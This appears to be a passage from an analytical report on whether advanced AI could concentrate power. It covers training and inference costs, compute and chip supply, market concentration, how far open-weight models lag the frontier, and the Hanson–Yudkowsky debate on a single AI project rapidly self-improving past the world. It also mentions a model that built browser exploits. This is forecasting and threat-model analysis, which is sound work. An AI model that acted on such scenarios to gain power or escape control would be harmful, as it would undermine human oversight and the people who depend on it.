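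These results come from men in wealthy, stable democracies. Nobody has comparable scores for the world's dictators, generals and billionaires, and ability may matter less where people gain power through violence or family ties.

### Why leaders are rarely the cleverest people

Even if intelligence helps people gain power at every level, the most powerful people need not be exceptionally intelligent. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. People who are z standard deviations above average in power will then be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average in intelligence. Someone who just makes the top 0.1 per cent for power is 3.1 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.3, which lies between Strenze's figures for income and occupation, that person's expected intelligence is 0.93 standard deviations above average, or the 82nd percentile.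 The Swedish chief executives are at almost exactly this level.

By the same formula, someone who barely makes the top 0.1 per cent for intelligence should, on average, be at only about the 82nd percentile for power.

Personality accounts for some of the rest. The interview score carried nearly twice as much weight as the cognitive score in predicting who became a chief executive. An extra centimetre of height also carried about as much weight as 0.9 IQ points.

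Capital and inheritance can make up for lower ability. Founders and heirs who ran their family's company scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive tests than chief executives of companies without a controlling family. Company size may explain part of that gap, since smaller companies tend to have lower-scoring chief executives.

Politicians need a coalition. Swedish voters choose mainly between lists of candidates drawn up by parties, and the largest party in a town's governing coalition picks the mayor. A brilliant person whom no party will nominate has almost no chance of becoming mayor. A mayor can give orders because people accept the authority of the office. Louis XIV became king of France at age four, and adults ruled in his name.

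Luck probably also plays a major role among top earners, along with the social environment they are born into, according to a University of Amsterdam (2023) press release about the Swedish earnings study. Early luck can build on itself, since one promotion brings the experience and contacts that lead to the next.

Not wanting power is only part of the reason many clever people don't have it. More than 60,000 of the Swedish men had a better combination of cognitive ability, interview score and height than the typical large-company chief executive. A third of those whose jobs the researchers could classify had gone into management. For every man who ran a large company, over a hundred men with a better combination held more junior management jobs.

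However, there were only about 150 large-company chief executives, so even if companies had chosen only from those 60,000 men, more than 99 per cent of the men would have missed out. Brilliant people rarely reach the top partly because there are so few top jobs, and their rarity there is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about what intelligence can achieve.

### Does this carry over to AI?

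A sceptic can argue that if brilliance rarely brings people power, it need not bring machines power either. Chess programs, for example, have been better than any human for about twenty years and have gained no power from it, because very little depends on winning at chess. A machine that was better than people at everything might still have no money, allies or legal authority.

This is a strong argument that intelligence does not turn into power by itself. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because the evidence covers only differences between people, which may be small compared with the difference between people and a future machine. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most because nearly all of them are tall.

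We can calculate how much a wider range might matter. Suppose intelligence varied k times as much as it does among people, each extra unit still added the same amount to income, and everything else that affects income stayed the same. The correlation would rise from r to

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With k = 5, the correlation between intelligence and income would rise from 0.20 to 0.71. Intelligence would then account for about half of the variation in income instead of 4 per cent.

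But nobody knows what k would be for a future AI, and we can't estimate it from IQ scores because they only rank people. We also don't know whether each extra unit would keep adding the same amount. Researchers disagree about whether the relationship flattens or steepens even among the best-paid men in neighbouring countries. The narrow human range is a good reason not to take much comfort from these studies, but it does not show that a superhuman machine would be powerful.

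A better reason to expect AI to be different is that it can be copied, which would matter even if no AI were smarter than a good human professional. A gifted person has one body and limited working hours, whereas copies of an AI can divide up a project. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person can also do a year's thinking in about five weeks, though experiments and other people's decisions would still take time.

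On average, the Swedish executives scored slightly lower on the cognitive tests than doctors, lawyers and engineers, yet large companies employ many lawyers and engineers. Executives have power because they direct other people's intelligence, so their own matters less. An AI company's owners would be in the same position if their machines followed instructions. They could start with money, legal rights and political contacts, and add a workforce far larger than any they could hire.

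The sceptic's comparison therefore gives much more reason to doubt that a lone machine could gain power for itself than that people who already have some power could use AI to get more. Those people would still need others to accept their authority, which copies of an AI cannot directly supply, however many there are. But they might need fewer allies, because machines could do work that now requires the cooperation of people who can refuse.

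Hired intelligence gives an advantage only if opponents can't hire as much of it. When both sides in a lawsuit have excellent lawyers, much of the lawyers' skill cancels out. The same would happen with AI if a producer's rivals could build or buy something nearly as good.

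## What does it take to manufacture general intelligence?

Whether rivals can match a producer's AI depends on what it takes to build, and companies have become much better at building AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in 28.9 hours on average. Most were freelance jobs in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The researchers gave the same briefs to AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later the figure was 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

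Progress in mathematics has been just as striking. In August 2026 OpenAI published AI solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science. According to a company statement quoted in Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026), nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least ten years. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Results like these are only a small part of mathematics, though. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but that by how much was hard to measure. In some areas mathematicians were posting twice as many papers as a year earlier, but the value of the extra papers was unclear.

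AI remains weaker at ordinary jobs than these results suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Fable 5.2 can make a robot solve a puzzle cube or unscrew a bottle cap, which is impressive for a language model but far short of what plumbing requires.

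Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well. By that standard, nobody has manufactured it yet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a phrase that fits what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. But if general intelligence only means solving problems across many kinds of task, including new ones, companies already sell it.

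### How a developer makes a model

The inputs are chips, electricity, data, researchers and algorithms. The output is a file of numbers called parameters, which can run to a trillion or more.

Developers start with pretraining. They feed the model a huge amount of text and have it predict each token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it would have done slightly better. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the algorithm makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

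The second stage now contributes a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

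Training an AI model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. The marginal cost, which is the cost of one more use, is low. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why, using the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that anyone can download. As the model writes, the chips have to read the parameters from memory repeatedly, which takes nearly a millisecond each time. But one reading can serve hundreds of users at once, so each user's share of the cost is small. After checking its calculations against real tests, Epoch estimates that the rack can write 400,000 tokens a second if each request contains 8,000 tokens and each answer 1,000.

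AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If each chip in the rack costs $40,000 and lasts four years, the chips together cost about $82 an hour. Electricity adds $12 an hour if the rack draws 120 kilowatts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rack produces 1.44 billion tokens an hour, so by this rough estimate a million tokens, or about 750,000 words of English, cost less than 7 cents.

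Real costs are higher, because chips sometimes sit idle and need buildings, networks and staff. Costs also rise steeply with the amount of text the model has to keep in context, since the chips must reread each user's text separately. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when agents work on software, Epoch's estimate of total output falls by a factor of 40. The same million tokens would then cost about $2.60. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, but that price also has to cover research, and the model may need more computation per token.

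Some very valuable work is cheap even at list prices. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement in which OpenAI put the token cost of its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison takes this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, and points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

### How many workers does one training run produce?

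Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run it. Suppose it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens in three months. To write one token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much calculation as making the prediction. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.) In another three months the chips could therefore generate

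15 trillion × 6/2 = 45 trillion tokens

Suppose a person thinks at 10 tokens a second and works 480 hours in three months (12 weeks of 40 hours). That person produces 10 × 3,600 × 480 tokens, or about 17.3 million. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens is the three-month output of about 2.6 million people.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody knows how many tokens a second of human thought is worth. People speak at only about three tokens a second, and using that figure would more than triple the answer. Other corrections lower it:

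- **Reading.** The calculation spends every operation on writing. If the model processes eight tokens of input for each token it writes, only a ninth of the 45 trillion is output.
- **Memory.** Chips can process all the tokens of a training text at once but must write new ones in order, so they often wait for data from memory. They would probably generate fewer than 45 trillion tokens.
- **Wasted thought.** Models often use far more tokens than a person would need. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's employees used about 1 million output tokens each per day, and the $300 a day that some Apple engineers may spend on AI would buy about 5 million. A person thinking at 10 tokens a second produces only 288,000 in an eight-hour day. If tokens replaced human thought one for one, an Apple engineer who spent the full allowance would have 17 full-time assistants.

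| Assumption | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 2.6 million |
| A day's work takes 1 million output tokens | 750,000 |
| The model reads eight tokens for each one it writes | 290,000 |
| A day's work takes 5 million output tokens | 150,000 |
| The model reads eight tokens for each one it writes, and a day's work takes 5 million output tokens | 17,000 |

None of these figures accounts for the quality of the output. Epoch estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. If a person produces 10 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, that equals the output of between 210 million and 8.4 billion people. But AI did not do anything close to the work of a second human workforce in 2025, when the best agent could complete 2.5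 per cent of the freelance projects.

The calculation is more useful for showing how suddenly the supply can grow. If a model can do a job properly, its developer can have thousands of copies doing that job as soon as training ends.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

The leading developers spend billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute (the chips and calculation AI uses) and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

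A single model's final training run accounts for little of this. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal notes that outsiders had assumed far more.

Anthropic has not published what such a run costs, but we can estimate it. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million hours on one H100. Renting the chip for that long at $2 to $3 an hour would cost between $140 million and $210 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If all of them could work on one run, they would finish it in less than two days.

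Most of the fixed cost goes on working out what to run. Longterm Wiki summarises an estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and for models OpenAI never released.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than bigger training runs to the recent growth in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. A rival that knew Anthropic's methods could copy a model for a small fraction of what Anthropic spent on learning how to make it.

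### Why last year's ability gets cheap

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast algorithms are improving. Since most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models master them, the researchers combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

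C = k ln F + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.168 on average by comparing small and large models that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. So the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold each year.

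At that rate, a model that costs $180 million to train today would cost $30 million next year and $5 million the year after. Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have delivered just over half of that without any increase in compute.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on k, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues' range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Still, a fast rate is plausible. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition program from 2012 fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year, even though far fewer people worked on AI then.

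Algorithms may also have improved faster in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. However, the rise in benchmark scores has not sped up as much, and reinforcement learning can raise those scores with almost no change in loss.

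Clever ideas can't replace chips, because how much an idea helps can depend on how much compute is available. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer did as well as an older design with six times the compute. In a run of 10¹⁷, it did as well as the older design with 28 times the compute. Someone with few chips would have gained much less from the transformer, and might not have noticed how much it could help at larger scale.

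Testing ideas takes compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in their models. For those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year.

Customers have benefited from efficiency gains. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, cost about half as much as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Within weeks Anthropic launched Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. In November Fable 5.2 was better and cheaper than the previous version.

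But the best available answer to a hard question has not necessarily become cheaper, because newer models often spend longer thinking. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a leading set of benchmarks, and used almost four times as many tokens as the typical model. That is much less than a day of an engineer's work costs, but far too much to pay for tidying up an email. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks, and expect this to be true of more tasks as models advance.

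### The limits set by chips and power

The big cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, mostly because of AI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some of this pays for data-centre leases and power contracts that will add computing capacity only later. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months.

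Money alone cannot speed up AI chip production much. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit, as tighter constraints in 2025 than the processors themselves. Only a handful of firms can supply either, which affects who controls AI.

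Electricity is a small part of the cost of each token, but it is a large obstacle to producing more of them because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, 1.7 million H100s would need about two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Cheaper compute has not relieved the shortage, because people respond by using more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Epoch estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate with a model of fixed size grows 3.4 times a year, while demand grows about tenfold, though it considers its demand estimates highly uncertain. After two years at those rates, supply would be about 12 times as large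 and demand 100 times. Both trends can't continue, because usage can't exceed supply. Epoch expects the price of the best models to rise until some customers switch to smaller ones.

Smaller models will soon be as good as today's best, so any given level of machine intelligence is scarce only briefly. Large quantities of the newest level stay scarce for longer, because chips and power limit how many copies anyone can run, however little each one costs. A company with the best model but too few chips therefore has to choose how many copies to use for its own research and how many to rent to customers.

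## Can a few producers keep control of the supply?

A few companies make the strongest AI models, and the leader keeps changing. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind. In November Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored at 174 to Astra's 169.

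Four rivals have less power than a single producer would, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. Together they could still have a lot of power if nobody else could match them.

### Why production tends to concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gave the first full economic account of why only a few companies might survive. Because the cost of developing a model is fixed, a company with more customers can charge each of them less. Suppose that developing a model costs $10 billion and generating a million tokens costs $2. For a company that sells 5 quadrillion tokens, development adds $2 per million, for a total of $4. A company with the same costs that sells a fifth as many tokens must charge $12 per million to break even. The larger company could charge $6, make a profit and drive the smaller one out. Economists call a market a natural monopoly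 if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several could.

One model also serves many industries. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a language model that can plan a holiday and check computer code. The developer of a general-purpose model can therefore spread its costs over far more customers than a specialist.

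Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip, with a small lead bringing in customers and money that widen it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-run contest between open and closed models as mainly economic, because only real revenue from AI brings in further investment.

Interconnects also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, sees much less of what its users do.

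But the market had not tipped when Korinek and Vipra wrote. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of their paper, mentions fierce price competition and a new company that came close to the top within 17 months. Low prices don't prove that competition will last, though. When rival products are nearly identical, sellers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. That leaves nothing to pay for development, and the companies with the least money may have to give up.

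Latecomers need less compute to match an existing model, which also weakens the natural-monopoly argument. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that waits six months needs only about 40 per cent as much. Economies of scale therefore protect a company's position at the frontier much better than they protect any particular model from competition.

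### Who controls the chips?

Chips are harder to copy than models. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML took decades to develop these machines with specialised suppliers in several countries.

Nvidia's position is the least secure of the three, because large customers can design their own chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled its shipments of computing power from one quarter of 2026 to the next, according to Epoch AI. But Google's chips also come from TSMC's factories, so competition in chip design does not remove the manufacturing bottleneck.

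None of these three companies makes a frontier model, and they sell to competing AI developers, so their dominance does not give any one developer control of AI. But it does make it difficult for a country to build AI without the approval of the governments that regulate these companies.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, by Epoch AI's count. These shares could change quickly, because the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total AI computing power grows at the same rate, a buyer that couldn't get new chips for a year would lose 60 per cent of its share.

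AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which also develop competing models. Korinek and Vipra expected such ties to grow. *AI monopolies*, a summary by Economic Policy, which published their paper, describes strong incentives for AI developers to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with companies that sell consumer products.

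### How rivals catch up

Much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is public. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every leading language model since has built on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much public knowledge improved between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model-building recipe and a public training dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a newcomer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute, using only public recipes and data.

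Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier run, so the proportions may differ at full scale. If data matters most there too, closed developers have something they can protect, because a departing employee can remember an idea but not a training dataset.

Employees leave and take ideas with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

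Rivals can also learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. In a method called distillation, a rival asks the developer's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This works only if the developer lets outsiders use the model, and the developer can make it harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts.

A competitor could steal a complete model. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI better than the best human researchers, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. China would still need chips to run it. With about a seventh of America's computing power, it could run about a seventh as many copies if it used its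 chips equally well.

Rivals have already come close with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 11 times as much compute, although Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

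### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the clearest test of whether producers can keep an ability to themselves, because no company can withdraw weights once they are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

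Other researchers have measured the lag differently. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of models' ability to break into computer systems. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

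| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, December 2026 | 3 months (6 for American models) |
| Epoch AI | General, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |

The lag has probably shrunk since 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and between 2 and 3.5 months more recently. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

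A lag measured on a single date can mislead, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. The lag also depends on the test. When Moonshot announced the model in October, it ranked second among all models on another general index, ahead of Fable 5.1, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The longer lags in cybersecurity suggest that a general score can hide weaknesses in the abilities that matter most for power, although Barry's comparison came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

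Even a six-month lag gives the leaders little lasting control over a dangerous ability. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws they fixed and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It could not do the same to Chrome. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) infers from a joint warning by American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

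### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons use release dates, but a company has a model before it releases it. The lag in ability is therefore

lag between releases + time the closed developer held its model back − time the open developer held its model back

Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 20 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot would then have been 104 days behind (64 + 60 − 20), rather than the 64 days between the two releases. If the open developer waits longer than the closed one before release, the actual lag is shorter than the gap between releases. Moonshot announced its model at least 11 days before it published the weights.

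Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and there are signs that the delay before release can matter. OpenAI announced Astra's ten solutions in August, before it had released the model. The loss figures OpenAI published in November also include an internal model.

A company that keeps a model private can use it for its own research, and rivals can't distil it. But the company gives up revenue and user feedback, and a competitor may release an equally good model in the meantime. Companies are therefore more likely to hold a model back for long if they think its research is worth more than its sales, which could be the case if AI became good enough at AI research.

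### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local progress

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. He expected general intelligence to depend on a few deep insights into how to design a mind, which a small team might find. Once the team's AI could improve its own design, each improvement would help it make the next, and it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or even hours. Rivals would benefit little from the leader's work, because parts made for one kind of mind would not work in another.

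Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements, made in different places by people who buy from, copy and learn from one another. To overtake the world, a project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined. Farming and industry both made growth much faster, but neither let a small group take over the world. Hanson expected intelligent machines to need huge amounts of knowledge and many specialised tools, which different firms would make and trade.

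Hanson's view of how widely progress would spread has held up better so far. Nobody has built a frontier model in secret with a small team and a few computers. The leading AI companies depend on a worldwide supply chain, spend billions of dollars a year and stay within months of one another. They use similar designs, so an improvement that works for one usually works for others.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how general a single system could be. Companies trained one kind of network on a vast amount of text, and it learned to translate, write programs and prove theorems. They did not have to assemble an AI from thousands of specialised products. Hanson's idea of shared knowledge still applies in a different form, since competing companies train on much of the same text.

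Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens after AI can do most of the work of improving AI. Until recently people did nearly all of that work, so the history since 2008 is a weaker test of this prediction.

### Would AI research by AI lengthen the lead?

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Whether one happens depends partly on how fast research gets harder. Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. Each time the company's total research to date doubles, the efficiency of its algorithms doubles r times, which lets the same chips do proportionally more research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

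Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next two take a little over four months and then three. If r is 0.5, they take 12 and 24 months, so progress slows instead of exploding. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. Nobody knows what r is for frontier AI, and it could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

This simple model also leaves out experiments. If 40 per cent of the time needed to improve an AI model goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could make progress at most 2.5 times as fast. They might partly overcome this limit by choosing better experiments, but a company with few chips would still be at a disadvantage.

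There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at confidential evidence from inside the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

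Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest version of their model put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

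These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Several of the group's simpler extrapolations point to late 2027 or mid-2028, but most assume that recent trends will continue. Lifland and colleagues also say their explanation of why their earlier model failed is highly preliminary.

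OpenAI's figures are public but hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests how this could have happened without AI speeding up the research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once.

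Benchmark scores had not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in December METR researchers suggested this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. This is only a hypothesis, and confirming it would not show whether AI caused the faster progress.

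The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the company was catching up with an old discovery, rather than because it was benefiting from AI that does research. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, improving about twice as fast once the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. If this is right, OpenAI's breakthrough gave it an advantage for about a year before Anthropic matched its pace and overtook it.

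*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) raises the objection that part of the past progress in algorithms may have depended on companies buying more chips, since some algorithms, like the transformer, help most in large training runs. If so, a company that relied on research alone would progress more slowly than we would expect from past progress. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

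Faster progress can make a lead more valuable without making it longer. Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient each year, and a rival makes the same progress as the leader three months later. The leader's algorithms are then about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. If both companies progress ten times as fast and the rival is still three months behind, the leader's algorithms are about 88 times as efficient. An open-weight model that arrives three months late would then constrain the leader much less than it does now.

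The lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If one company alone sped up its research by a factor of 1.7, it would gain an extra 8.4 months of progress, measured at the old pace, in a year. But rivals already use AI in their own research, and an open-weight model three months behind the frontier may give them much of the same help. The most worrying case is a company that has plenty of chips, keeps its best research model private and protects it from theft. Even then, rivals might catch up if research became much harder for the leader.

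### What governments can control

Governments have the most control over chips and data centres. They can block exports. The United States has stopped sales of advanced chips to China, and the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines there. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs as much electricity as a city. Most of the world's AI computing power is on American soil, so the US government could in principle inspect it or shut it down.

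Restricting releases is harder. A government can order companies under its authority not to publish a model's weights, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot, whose best open model is about three months ahead of Amazon's. Chip controls also work slowly against existing models, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier models within a year.

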